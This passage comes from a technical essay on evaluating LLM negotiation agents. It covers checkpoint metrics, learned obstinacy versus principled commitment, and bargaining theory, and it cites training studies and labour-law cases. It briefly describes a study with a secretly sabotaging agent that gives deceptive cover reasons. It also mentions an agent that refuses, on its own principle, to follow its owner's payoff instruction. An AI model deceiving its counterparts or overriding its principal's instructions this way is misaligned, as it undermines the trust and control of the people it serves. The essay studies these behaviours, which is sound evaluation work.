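| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $476.00 | $481.40 | 0.18 |

When the buyer opened instead, the average price fell to $422.60 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and $434.70 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. But Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $485.60, more than in either other condition, so letting the agent make the first offer doesn't reliably protect it.

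Because the researchers chose the first price, differences in what sellers knew can't explain why final prices changed. But the paper doesn't mention telling buyers that the price was arbitrary, so a buyer could reasonably have taken $550 as a sign of a higher cost. The seller was also a language model, and it may have conceded less from $520 than from $550, or ended up lower because it started lower. The averages include only completed deals.

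None of these five studies fully excludes the informational explanation. The camera experiment would need the smallest changes to do so: a sentence telling the buyer that a computer drew the first price, a rule against accepting that price, and a scripted seller in place of the language model. It would also need newer models as buyers, since the three it used are several generations old.

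## Signs to watch for during training

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, were among the first to train agents to negotiate in ordinary English. Two parties divided a few books, hats and balls, which they valued differently. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations. Some then practised against a fixed copy of the imitation model through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Others planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue, and some did both.

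The agents that pursued points in these ways tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked better on the simulated partner than on people, who often walked away even though they got 0 out of a possible 10 points if the negotiation failed.

| Agent | Deals with simulated partner (%) | Deals with people (%) | Points with simulated partner | Points with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.9 | 76.5 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
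| Reinforcement learning | 89.9 | 67.3 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Planning | 92.9 | 72.1 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Both | 94.4 | 57.2 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The agent that combined both methods had the best results with the simulated partner. With people, it closed the fewest deals and scored about the same as plain imitation. Someone who followed only the results with the simulated partner would have seen steady progress. Lewis and colleagues describe the repetition without counting it, so it's unclear how many deals it prevented.

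### What to log at each checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent from partway through training. At each one, a tester can run the same set of negotiations and log five things:

- **The opening demand relative to the budget.** A buyer with a budget of 50 that opens by offering 20 has a ratio of 0.4, and a lower ratio means a higher demand. The tester should log the spread as well as the average, because a buyer that always offers 40 per cent of its budget has the same average as one that offers 20 per cent for some products and 60 per cent for others.
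- **Repeated offers.** This is the share of turns in which the agent names its previous price again or refuses without naming a new one. The tester should compare prices, not sentences, since an agent can reword the same demand.
- **The length of each negotiation.**
- **The deal rate where a deal is possible.**
- **Exits where no deal is possible.** The tester should count leaving separately from running out of time.

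An extreme opening is a weak sign by itself. When Bergemann and colleagues compared five leading models, OpenAI's o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost as a seller, while the others opened at about twice theirs. But o3 also conceded the fastest, giving up 55 per cent of the remaining distance to its cost per round, and it closed 95.6 per cent of the possible deals. (The concession figure covers only completed deals. A tester looking for rigidity should include failed negotiations, where an agent that never concedes is most likely to show up.)

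Combinations of changes are more informative:

| Change between checkpoints | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Opening demands rise, but repeated offers stay rare and the deal rate holds | The agent is tougher but still concedes |
| Opening demands, repeated offers and length all rise, and the deal rate falls | A deadlock, which may pass |
| Openings become more alike across products and repeated offers rise, while deals hold up with the training counterpart but fall with another | A habit that suits the training counterpart |
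| The deal rate falls where a deal is possible, but exits don't increase where none is | The agent refuses more often without judging better |

Early in training, the deal rate can be low simply because the agent writes commands that the software can't read. In the first 20 steps of Bergemann and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the models were mostly learning to write valid commands. The tester should therefore log invalid messages too.

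### A deadlock that passed

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) logged most of these measurements while training a buyer, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. It bargained over Amazon products for up to six rounds with a seller running the untrained version of the same model. Neither side knew the other's limit, and the software prevented the seller from going below its cost.

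For a completed deal, the buyer's reward was

(budget − price) ÷ |budget − cost|,

which is its share of the surplus when the budget exceeds the cost. When the cost exceeds the budget, any deal earns a negative reward. A failed negotiation earned 0, and offering more than the budget or breaking the required format earned −1. Training lasted 60 iterations of 512 negotiations each.

Before training, the buyer opened with offers close to its full budget. Over the first 12 iterations its opening offers fell steeply and its reward rose. Between iterations 12 and 20 the opening offers reached a low point, and the seller kept refusing. The deal rate was the lowest of the run, negotiations were the longest, and the reward stopped rising because a few very good deals offset many failures. From iteration 20 to 30 the buyer opened slightly higher and the deal rate recovered. After that its opening offers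 fell again, but the deal rate stayed at about 90 per cent.

A tester who looked only at iteration 16 couldn't have known that the deadlock would pass. The buyer later raised its opening offers because very low ones had stopped working, which distinguished its behavior from a settled habit. If it had kept opening that low while deals kept failing, the tester would have had good reason to suspect a habit.

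An agent loses reward when it deadlocks with its training counterpart, so training tends to push it out of deadlock. It loses no reward for a fixed demand that the counterpart accepts, so that demand can persist through training without causing long negotiations or a low deal rate. The agent may therefore still be making a fixed demand even if the log shows a healthy recovery from deadlock.

Liu and colleagues attribute the recovery to better persuasion, and point out that negotiations became longer again after iteration 30. Their separate figures for possible and impossible deals complicate this explanation, because length peaked around iteration 20 and then settled at a lower level when a deal was possible, while negotiations stayed longer when none was. A tester who logs only the overall length can't tell whether an agent is bargaining patiently or arguing at length over an impossible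 deal.

### Whether the recovered buyer adapts

The trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.766 on 128 products it hadn't seen in training, up from 0.013 before training. The best untrained buyer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, earned 0.402.

In one example, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a cologne that had cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50 and then its whole budget, which the seller accepted. The trained buyer opened at $10. The seller said it couldn't go below $30, the buyer offered $25, and the seller asked for $35. The buyer then offered $30, said it could go no higher, and got the cologne. The buyer may have offered $30 because the seller had named that minimum, or it may have been about to offer $30 anyway.

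The researchers also tested the buyer against GPT-5.4 as a seller, and against the training seller when it was told to beg, insult or refuse almost every offer. In the table, the average reward divided by the deal rate is roughly the share of the surplus the trained buyer took per deal.

| Seller | Deals, trained buyer (%) | Deals, GPT-5.4 buyer (%) | Trained buyer's share per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
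| Training seller | 92.0 | 91.8 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0 | 91.4 | 0.54 |
| Begging | 76.6 | 89.3 | 0.91 |
| Insulting | 73.2 | 63.7 | 0.68 |
| Unyielding | 40.0 | 6.6 | 0.29 |

The buyer closed 40 per cent of its negotiations with the unyielding seller by giving up most of the surplus, so it didn't simply repeat a low price until the end. But these results don't show that it was responding to the seller. The Boulware program that Baarslag and colleagues tested followed a fixed schedule, and it also gave up more to a tougher opponent.

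With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer closed far fewer deals than the GPT-5.4 buyer did. Lewis and colleagues' agents similarly lost deals when they negotiated with people instead of the simulated partner. But the trained buyer's average reward was more than twice the GPT-5.4 buyer's (0.408 against 0.182), so its selectiveness may have been justified.

A tester can check whether the buyer adapts by running it against the three scripted counterparts, which concede quickly, slowly or never, and comparing its offers after the opening.

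The opening offer needs a separate test. In the cologne example, the budget was exactly 80 per cent of the $70 list price. If most products have a similar ratio, a buyer that bases its opening offer on the list price will look the same in the log as one that bases it on its budget. To distinguish them, the tester can keep the list price at $70 and lower the budget to $40. If the buyer still opens at $10, its opening offer doesn't depend on the budget over this range, though that isn't necessarily a mistake.

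The training couldn't show how the buyer responds to changes in its fallback or deadline, because neither varied. A failed negotiation was always worth 0, and the limit was always six rounds.

Exits also need their own entry in the log. Where no deal was possible, the buyer's reward rose from −0.438 towards 0, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it learned to walk away. But running out of time also earns a reward of 0, so a buyer that recognises an impossible deal can get the same reward as one that keeps haggling until the end. The overall deal rate is also hard to interpret. Four buyers closed between 91 and 92 per cent of their negotiations with the training seller, which may simply be the share in which a deal was possible.

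### Firmness that one stage added and the next removed

Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself, then trained against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the models at every stage against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models hadn't met in training. Each table cell gives the results before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning, for negotiations where a deal was possible. The surplus share covers only completed deals.

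| Model and role | Counterpart | Deals (%) | Share of surplus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 70 → 86 → 70 | 22 → 41 → 20 |
| 8B buyer | o3-mini | 67 → 79 → 70 | 11 → 36 → 12 |
| 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | 80 → 70 → 78 | 33 → 61 → 32 |
| 8B seller | o3-mini | 70 → 57 → 69 | 25 → 65 → 26 |
| 14B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 97 → 72 → 96 | 23 → 45 → 22 |
| 14B buyer | o3-mini | 95 → 64 → 94 | 13 → 37 → 13 |
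| 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 97 → 49 → 99 | 39 → 58 → 40 |
| 14B seller | o3-mini | 95 → 41 → 96 | 33 → 61 → 38 |

Imitation raised the surplus share in all eight rows and cut the deal rate in six. The exception was the 8B buyer, which had negotiated so poorly that learning the basics probably brought it both more deals and better ones. Reinforcement learning then reversed nearly all of these changes. The researchers attribute this to a reward that gave no credit for surplus when the agent walked away, even from a bad deal, so closing usually had the higher expected reward.

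An agent's share of the surplus on completed deals can rise while the agent captures less overall. Multiplying that share by the deal rate gives a rough figure for what the agent captures across all possible deals. After imitation, this figure fell from 38 to 29 per cent for the 14B seller facing GPT-4.1, although the seller's share per deal had risen by almost half. For the 14B buyer, it rose from 23 to 32 per cent. Both agents had a higher share per deal and fewer deals, so a tester looking only at those two trends would have missed that imitation helped the buyer and hurt the seller.

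Negotiations in which no deal could benefit both sides help show whether new refusals reflect better judgement. Before training, the 14B seller made no deals with GPT-4.1 in these cases, so it had no room to improve, and nearly all of its new refusals were of trades that could have benefited both sides. The 8B seller made deals in 4 per cent of these cases before training. Imitation training cut that to 0.5 per cent, so some of its new refusals did reflect better judgement. After reinforcement learning, the rate returned to 4 per cent with GPT-4.1 and reached 6.5 per cent with o3-mini.

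Bergemann and colleagues also compared results across five price levels. Before training, buyers captured much less of the surplus when their budgets were low, with a gap of 15 to 25 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels. Imitation narrowed the gap to 7 to 9 points, including against the unfamiliar o3-mini. At the lowest level, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8 to 31.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning widened the gap again.

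These more even results are evidence against memorised prices, but like the rescaling test, they can't rule out a buyer that always bids the same percentage of an item's usual price. Deal rates were less even. After imitation, the 14B seller's deal rate with GPT-4.1 varied by 26 points between price levels.

### More selective concessions

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make agents repeat themselves. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including the game with books, hats and balls. In that game, the untrained model sometimes repeated almost the same proposal until the other side left. After reinforcement learning, 0.5 per cent of games ended without a deal, compared with 4.5 per cent for a version trained only by imitation.

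In a marketplace task, training lowered the buyer's average opening offer from 96 to 36 per cent of its reservation price. In another price task, based on Craigslist advertisements, Hua and colleagues tracked the buyer's successive offers on a scale where 0 is the buyer's target price and 1 is the listing price.

| Buyer | Opening | Second offer | Third offer | Fourth offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
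| Untrained | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| After imitation | −1.21 | −0.30 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| After reinforcement learning | −1.48 | −0.73 | −0.22 | 0.01 |

With a target of $209 and a listing price of $275, the fully trained buyer's offers would rise on average from about $111 to about $210 by the fourth offer. This buyer clearly concedes, but the averages don't show whether it adjusts its pace to the seller. The averages for later offers also include only the negotiations that lasted that long.

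A job interview task is better evidence that the agent's demands depend on its own payoffs. A worker and a recruiter negotiated five terms, each side with its own private values for them. After training, the worker got its preferred workplace in about 70 per cent of agreements, up from 39 per cent. If preferences vary between cases, an agent that always asked for the same workplace would get its preferred one only some of the time. The trained agent apparently used its values to decide which terms to insist on and which to concede.

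Tracking firm language is a poor substitute for examining the demands. After reinforcement learning, phrases such as "final offer" had risen from 2 to 43 per cent of messages in the job interviews but stayed at 2 per cent in the game with books, hats and balls, even though the agent trained on that game had become better at keeping valuable items. The buyer in Liu and colleagues' cologne example said it could go no higher than $30 when it had another $26 to spend.

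### Testing responsiveness at every checkpoint

All of these measurements can improve while an agent becomes less responsive. Suppose an agent trains against a counterpart that usually accepts a demand of 70 out of 100. At each checkpoint, the tester also runs the matched-pair test, with the agent's fallback at either 10 or 30 and the counterpart's at 10. The predicted rise in the demand is again 10.

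| Iteration | Deals in training (%) | Share of surplus in training (%) | Demand, fallback 10 | Demand, fallback 30 | Responsiveness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 84 | 52 | 64 | 68 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 91 | 60 | 69 | 70 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 94 | 64 | 70 | 70.4 | 0.04 |

By iteration 60 the agent closes more deals on better terms, but its demand hardly depends on its fallback any more.

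Toughness alone can cause part of such a fall, because an agent that claims a larger fixed fraction of the surplus responds less to its own fallback. The demands of 58 and 70 in the table match fractions of 60 and 75 per cent. That increase would lower the ratio from 0.8 to 0.5, but it can't explain a ratio of 0.04. The tester can confirm this by also varying the counterpart's fallback and adding up the two effects, as before.

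Small changes between checkpoints may be due to chance. With 100 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 6, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between two checkpoints' ratios is about 0.24. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 is within that margin, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.1 is well outside it. Frequent testing also produces false alarms, so a fall that lasts several checkpoints is much more convincing than a single low result.

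The tester should also run the test on the untrained model. If its ratio is already 0.04, training didn't cause the problem. If failed negotiations always pay 0 in training, as they did for Liu and colleagues' buyer, a fallback of 30 will be unfamiliar to the agent. The tester should therefore check at every checkpoint that the agent still understands the instruction. When the ratio falls, the tester can run more tests on the checkpoints saved around the iteration where the fall began.

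## Telling principled firmness from learned obstinacy

An agent that demands 70 regardless of its fallback may have learned a habit in training, but a party can also have good reasons to hold firm. Both produce a flat concession curve. A tester can often tell them apart by removing whatever would justify holding firm and checking whether the demand changes.

### Simpler causes to rule out

The agent may have had no room to concede, for example because its fallback was 58 and the offer was 55. A tester who set the fallback knows this, but someone reading the record of a real negotiation may not.

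Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, analyse a seller whose production cost the buyer can't see. Suppose the buyer values the item at 100, the cost is either 20 or 50, and the buyer offers 40. A seller with a cost of 50 would lose 10 by accepting, so it can credibly refuse. When obstinate players are very rare, this seller asks for 100 in every equilibrium, while a seller with a cost of 20 asks for less. An observer who assumed that every seller's cost was 20 would mistake the high-cost seller for an obstinate one.

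An agent may also hold firm because it was instructed to. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five language-model agents negotiate over a series of projects. Some were told to count a deal as a success if it beat their fallback and kept their main priorities. "Hard-bargaining" agents were told to aim higher than their fallback and concede only once they had evidence that the others were unlikely to offer more. If a tester replaces such an instruction with a neutral one and the demand falls, the instruction was at least part of the cause, and the tester can then question whoever wrote it.

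The agent's own explanation isn't enough to show whether it is being principled or obstinate. In the same experiments, one party secretly wanted the talks to fail and had to give public reasons that fitted its cover identity. The other agents rated each party after every game and identified the saboteur within a few games, because its behaviour over several games revealed a motive that a plausible explanation could hide in a single game.

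Finally, the agent may lack a fact, such as how much time remains in talks without a clock. It may also have the fact but fail to work out what follows from it. TERMS-Bench examined this possibility by telling models the counterpart's type outright.

### A demand that changed when someone did the counting

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, shows how easily a failure to use known facts can pass for greed. Three copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group, with instructions to get the best payoff for it. One representative requested a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted. A single "no" left every group with its fallback. These were the payoffs in one game:

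| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Proposer's favourite | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The proposer had seen all the payoffs and knew that its offer needed three votes, but it still offered its favourite plan. The requester, which would have lost 9 points under that plan, voted no, so the proposer's group got 41 when it could have had 57.

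Ali ran 60 such games with two copies of the proposer in each. Ali gave both copies the payoffs, the request and a reminder about the three votes, but gave only one the number of groups that would gain under each plan. Agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 of 60 without these counts to 31 of 60 with them, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95 per cent interval 18.8 to 58.5). In 26 games only the copy with the counts reached such an agreement, and in one game only the copy without them did.

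The proposer could have worked out the counts from the payoffs. A fixed habit of demanding the most would have produced the same offers with or without the counts, so it can't explain the offers that changed. It could still explain the 29 remaining failures, including the game in the table, where the proposer made the same offer after seeing the counts.

The improvement doesn't show that the proposer learned to predict votes, either. As Ali points out, it could have succeeded by choosing any plan marked with a three. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would have offered one of them half the time. The counts raised the proposer's rate from far below half to about half.

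An earlier version of the experiment added the counts and the reminder together, and agreements rose from 1 to 37 of 60. That version couldn't show which addition had helped.

The votes also show firmness with an obvious cause. Across the 120 offers in the later version, the representative whose group stood to lose rejected all 83 harmful offers, while all 37 offers that benefited everyone passed. In all 60 games, the requester had asked for a plan that benefited everyone, and every offer it blocked was worth less to its group than the fallback. Someone who saw only the ballots might miss this and call it obstructive. Each voter saw the offer next to its own fallback, which made voting an easier decision than proposing.

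### Commitments that work because they don't bend

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why a party might give up its freedom to concede. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that the buyer will refuse a higher price, since a purchase at $17,000 would still leave the buyer $3,000 better off. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if it pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave it

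20,000 − 17,000 − 5,000 = −2,000,

which is worse than no purchase. The bet has changed the buyer's reservation price from $20,000 to $16,000. If the seller can see the bet and would rather sell at $16,000 than keep the house, it should accept that price.

A tester who knew only that the house was worth $20,000 to the buyer would call its refusals rigid. The buyer gains from the bet because its demand no longer responds to pressure, so the tester has to include any penalty for conceding when calculating the payoffs.

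Bets are only one way to make conceding harder. An owner can send an agent with instructions that nobody can change before the deadline. A union can stir up its members so much that its negotiators would lose their positions if they accepted less. A firm with many customers can argue that a discount for one would mean a discount for all. Each device works only if the other side knows about it. Otherwise, the agent gives up flexibility without gaining an advantage.

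Publicity matters for the same reason. A party can stake its reputation on a demand only if outsiders will learn both the demand and the final terms. In *Reputational Spillovers*, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) analyse a party that negotiates with two others who can each see its concessions. If it gives in to one, the other learns that it is flexible, so conceding hurts the party more than it would in a single negotiation. That gives the party a reason to stay firm, but the shared reputation never leaves it better off than two separate negotiations would, and can leave it worse off.

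Commitment is also risky. If the seller has already bound itself to $19,000, neither side can change its offer and the sale fails, although both would have preferred a price in between. So a failed deal doesn't show that the original commitment was a mistake or a habit.

### Copying an obstinate player

A party can gain from seeming committed even when it isn't. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two players dividing a sum, each of whom may be an obstinate type that never lowers its demand. A flexible player can make the same demand as an obstinate one and hope the other side gives in first.

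When offers can follow each other quickly, a flexible player gains nothing by lowering its demand a little. A small concession reveals that it is flexible, and it then has to accept the other side's terms almost immediately. So it keeps its original demand until it gives in completely, and until then its concession curve is as flat as an obstinate player's.

The timing of its surrender does depend on the situation. Call the players i and j, and let their demands be αi and αj, fractions that add up to more than 1. If j gives in, it gets the remainder, 1 − αi. Suppose it waits for a short time dt instead. With a discount rate of rj, the delay costs it

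rj · (1 − αi) · dt.

But i may give in during that time. If i gives in at a rate of λi, the chance is λi · dt, and j would then get αj instead of 1 − αi. The expected gain from waiting is

λi · dt · (αi + αj − 1).

In equilibrium these are equal, because otherwise j would strictly prefer either to give in or to wait. Therefore

λi = rj(1 − αi) ÷ (αi + αj − 1).

If both players demand 0.6 and both discount rates are 0.1, each player's concession rate is 0.1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2. Doubling both discount rates to 0.2 raises the concession rate to 0.4, and the chance that a given player is still holding out after five periods falls from 37 to 14 per cent. The demand is 0.6 in both cases, so a tester who recorded only demands would see no response to the higher discount rates.

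The rate at which i gives in after the start depends on j's discount rate, not i's own, but i's own costs affect how often it gives in immediately. Suppose each player has a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate, and only i's discount rate doubles. The model then predicts that i gives in immediately in 78 per cent of negotiations. In the other 22 per cent, it holds out at first, then gives in at the old rate of 0.2. A tester who raises only the agent's cost should therefore look for more immediate surrenders, not a higher rate of surrender later.

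The model also limits how long a flexible player can pretend to be obstinate. With both discount rates at 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of obstinacy on each side, every flexible player has given in after about 15 periods, so anyone still holding out is obstinate. With both rates at 0.2, every flexible player has given in after about 7.5 periods. Real agents won't follow these numbers exactly, but an agent that holds out equally long at every discount rate doesn't fit the model's flexible player well.

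Deadlines can make flexible players imitate obstinate ones for longer. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) models players who don't know exactly when the deadline will arrive. The flexible players copy obstinate demands and risk waiting, which produces a burst of deals shortly before the deadline. A tester who stops the talks halfway would see mostly flat demands from players who would have settled later.

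Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in an experiment also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, put obstinate types into a version of the Abreu–Gul game. Each player made one demand, and if the demands were incompatible, the players repeatedly chose between insisting and giving in. Players copied the obstinate types, as the theory predicts, but their demands were more aggressive and their conflicts longer than predicted. An agent that holds out somewhat longer than the formula allows may therefore still be behaving as people do.

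### When a better exit ends the imitation

Imitating an obstinate player helps only if the other side would rather give in than leave. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, show that when leaving is the better choice, flexible players reveal themselves as soon as they can. For example, if obstinate types demand 70 out of 100 and each side can leave for an outside option worth 33, a flexible player who believes that its opponent will never move takes the 33 instead of the 30 on offer. Pretending to be obstinate would therefore drive a flexible opponent away.

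The outside option principle predicts no change in demands here, because neither player would leave a roughly equal split for 33, whereas the theory of imitation predicts a large change. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) presents a more recent model with the same elements, which also predicts that talks end quickly. If commitment is very unlikely and the buyer has a private value and outside option, the buyer either accepts the seller's price or leaves at once.

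Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested the idea with people. Players took turns making offers over a sum that shrank by 10 per cent each round. In some sessions, each player had a 25 per cent chance of facing a computer program that always demanded 70 per cent, and everyone knew about the programs. The share of players' opening demands that were for exactly 70 per cent was 45 per cent when neither side could end the talks, and 13 per cent when either side could end them and give each player a third of the sum.

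Before the exit appeared, nobody could have told from those demands alone which players were truly obstinate. Most of the demands came from players who were copying the programs and stopped when copying no longer benefited them. Heggedal and colleagues treat the players who kept asking for more than two thirds as truly obstinate, and estimate that they made up 10 to 13 per cent of the human players. Opponents routinely rejected their demands, yet such demands remained common in later games.

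In sessions without the programs, about one opening demand in ten was aggressive (above two thirds), whether or not players could leave. The researchers suggest that these players had nothing to copy because they shared no idea of what an obstinate opponent would demand. A tester who wants to use an exit to detect imitation should tell both sides, in every arm, how common obstinate parties are and what they demand. Without that information, if the exit doesn't change demands, that is only weak evidence about whether the parties are imitating.

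### Fairness rules that leave fallbacks out

Suppose two firms fund a joint project 60/40 and agree to divide the proceeds in the same proportions. If one later finds a better alternative, the split stays the same. That can be the purpose of the rule, because it also protects a firm from losing part of its share when its alternatives get worse.

An agent that follows this rule has a responsiveness ratio of zero when its fallback changes. It still responds to its situation, because a different contribution would change its demand. People also accept losses for the sake of fairness. In the experiment by Heggedal and colleagues, some players took the exit and earned less rather than accept an unequal offer, and players used the exit more often than self-interest predicts. The extra exits cancelled the time saved by quicker agreements, so players were no better off overall than without an exit.

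A party can also use a principle as a bargaining tool. Schelling notes that nobody would believe a firm commitment to a wage of $2.07½, because $2.02¼ would seem just as good a place to stop. The number is more convincing if it comes from a rule such as profit sharing or a cost-of-living adjustment. So an agent might cite fairness either because it believes the rule applies or because the rule favours it.

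Swapping roles helps to tell principled firmness from learned obstinacy. If an agent follows the proportional rule when its firm supplied 60 per cent, it should ask for 40 per cent when it represents the other firm. If it argues for an equal split instead, it is choosing whichever principle gives it the larger share. An agent that always asks for half would pass this test if the contributions were equal, so the tester should use unequal ones.

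A fairness rule can be wrong for the job even if the agent sincerely holds it. If the owner told the agent to maximise its payoff, the agent disobeys when it refuses on principle to use a better fallback as leverage.

### Five tests on four agents

Suppose four agents each ask for 60 out of 100 and refuse an offer of 40. Neither side gets anything without a deal, and both have a discount rate of 0.1 per round. The instructions state that one party in twenty on each side never accepts less than 60. A scripted counterpart demands 60 throughout, and the tester stops each run after 30 rounds without telling the agent about this limit beforehand.

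- The **promiser's** owner has publicly told its other trading partners that it never accepts less than 60. If it broke this promise and they found out, it would lose 60 units in later deals.
- The **imitator** has made no promise. It hopes the counterpart will take it for an obstinate type.
- The **proportional agent** represents a firm that supplied 60 per cent of the money and follows the rule described above.
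- The **habitual agent** asks for 60 because its training counterpart usually accepted that demand.

The table shows what each agent should do when the tester makes one change at a time.

| Change | Promiser | Imitator | Proportional agent | Habitual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stated reason disappears | Settles for less than 60 | Accepts 40 almost at once | Asks for 50 | Asks for 60 |
| The agent takes the other role | Accepts 40 | Asks for 60 | Asks for 40 | Asks for 60 |
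| The talks are private and unrepeated | Settles for less than 60 | Asks for 60 | Asks for 60 | Asks for 60 |
| Both discount rates double | Never gives in | Asks for 60 but gives in sooner | Asks for 60 | Never gives in |
| Both sides can leave for 45 | Asks for 60 | Asks for about 50 | Asks for 60 | Asks for 60 |
| The agent alone can leave for 70 | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Asks for 60 |

**Removing the reason.** How a tester removes the reason for an agent's firmness depends on the agent. The promiser's owner publicly withdraws the promise. For the proportional agent, the tester makes the contributions equal. The imitator's firmness depends on the counterpart's doubt, so the tester tells both sides that the counterpart has read the agent's instructions and knows the agent is flexible. The tester has to guess the reason, and removing the wrong one may lead the tester to mistake a principled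 agent for a habitual one.

Swapping roles gives the counterpart the public promise or the larger contribution. A promiser that understood its old advantage should recognise the same advantage in the counterpart and accept 40. The imitator can pretend to be obstinate in either role, so it still demands 60, and this test can't distinguish it from the habitual agent.

**Privacy.** The tester tells the agent in its instructions that nobody else will learn the terms and that the parties will never meet again. The agent then has no reputation with outsiders to protect, but its demands still affect how this counterpart sees it, so the imitator keeps asking for 60. The tester can remove that motive too by making 40 a final offer, with no further rounds. The imitator should then accept, since it would otherwise get nothing.

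The tester raises both sides' discount rates, which makes delay worse for them, and records when each agent gives in. In the Abreu–Gul model, an imitator that gives in does so after 4.2 rounds on average when both rates are 0.1, and after 2.1 rounds when both are 0.2. The promiser shouldn't give in at either rate. If it accepted 40, it would lose 60 elsewhere, leaving it 20 units worse off than with no deal, however slow the talks are. The proportional agent might give in sooner if it cares about money as well as fairness.

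**Offering an exit.** If an exit is worth 45 to each side, the counterpart does better by taking it than by accepting the 40 left by a demand for 60. The imitator should then drop its pretence, while the promiser would still lose by asking for less than 60. A simpler test is to offer an exit worth 70 to the agent alone. No promise, pretence or contribution makes it sensible to ask for 60 when 70 is available, so an agent that still does so is ignoring the exit.

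The habitual agent's column never changes, but in several rows an agent with a good reason gives the same result. A tester who ran only the privacy test would find three agents still asking for 60 and could call all of them habitual. Passing one test doesn't clear an agent either, because a trained agent may have learned to compare its exit with its usual demand and still demand 60 whenever the exit is worth less.

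An agent can also have a good reason for its demand and still be making it out of habit. Suppose an agent demands 60, and its owner has made a public promise that justifies this. The agent may have learned to demand 60 in training and never used the promise. Its demand is correct until the owner withdraws the promise. The tester should therefore check what the agent demands when each reason is removed, even a reason that seems to explain the demand fully. To conclude that the demand stayed at 60, the tester needs the equivalence test described earlier, with a margin chosen in advance.

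### Good faith without concessions

American labour law has to distinguish firm bargaining from a mere show of bargaining. The National Labor Relations Act requires employers and unions to negotiate in good faith, but it doesn't require either side to accept a proposal or make a concession. Refusing to change a position is therefore not a violation in itself, so the authorities have to look at how a party reached and defended that position.

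The best-known case is General Electric, which gave in to a strike in 1946 and later called the settlement a "debacle". Lemuel Boulware, the vice-president after whom the Boulware tactic in negotiating software is named, then developed a new approach. The company studied what its workers wanted and what it could afford, then made a single "fair, firm offer" and publicised it heavily. The company's stated policy was to change the offer if the union pointed out facts the company had overlooked, but not merely because the union disagreed or applied pressure.

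The 1960 negotiations didn't match that description, as the Second Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (1969) recounts. The union wanted improved pension and insurance benefits to begin with the new contract in October instead of in January. The company first called the earlier date too costly. It then said it was discussing the level of benefits, not their cost, and later claimed incorrectly that pension increases had always begun in January. One of its negotiators promised to consider October, but the company withdrew that promise the same afternoon. One of its later explanations was that January was the time for New Year's resolutions.

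The union also proposed letting local branches move some of the money already on offer into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to the company. The company's chief negotiator replied that "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". The company refused to provide most of the cost figures that the union needed to rearrange its demands.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, ruled against the company in 1964. In *General Electric Company*, the NLRB found bad faith in the company's withholding of information, its attempts to deal with local branches separately, its take-it-or-leave-it insurance proposal, and its overall conduct. The Second Circuit upheld the decision without outlawing firm offers. It objected to combining take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with so much publicity about firmness that the company couldn't change its own position.

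*Boulwareism and Good Faith Collective Bargaining*, a law review article, suggests that Boulwareism seemed capable of reaching the same results as ordinary haggling more efficiently. The 1960 talks count against that view, since they led to a strike of about three weeks.

General Electric had committed itself, in Schelling's sense, because its publicity made any concession embarrassing. This gave it a strategic reason to refuse even a change that cost nothing. When the union was about to surrender, the company relaxed its position on retraining and let local branches choose. If it had been refusing out of habit, it would have been less likely to give way just when firmness stopped being useful. The company was still legally at fault, because good faith depends on whether a party remains open to persuasion, not on whether its refusal serves its interests. So a tester who finds a strategic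 reason for an agent's demand has not shown that the agent bargains in good faith.

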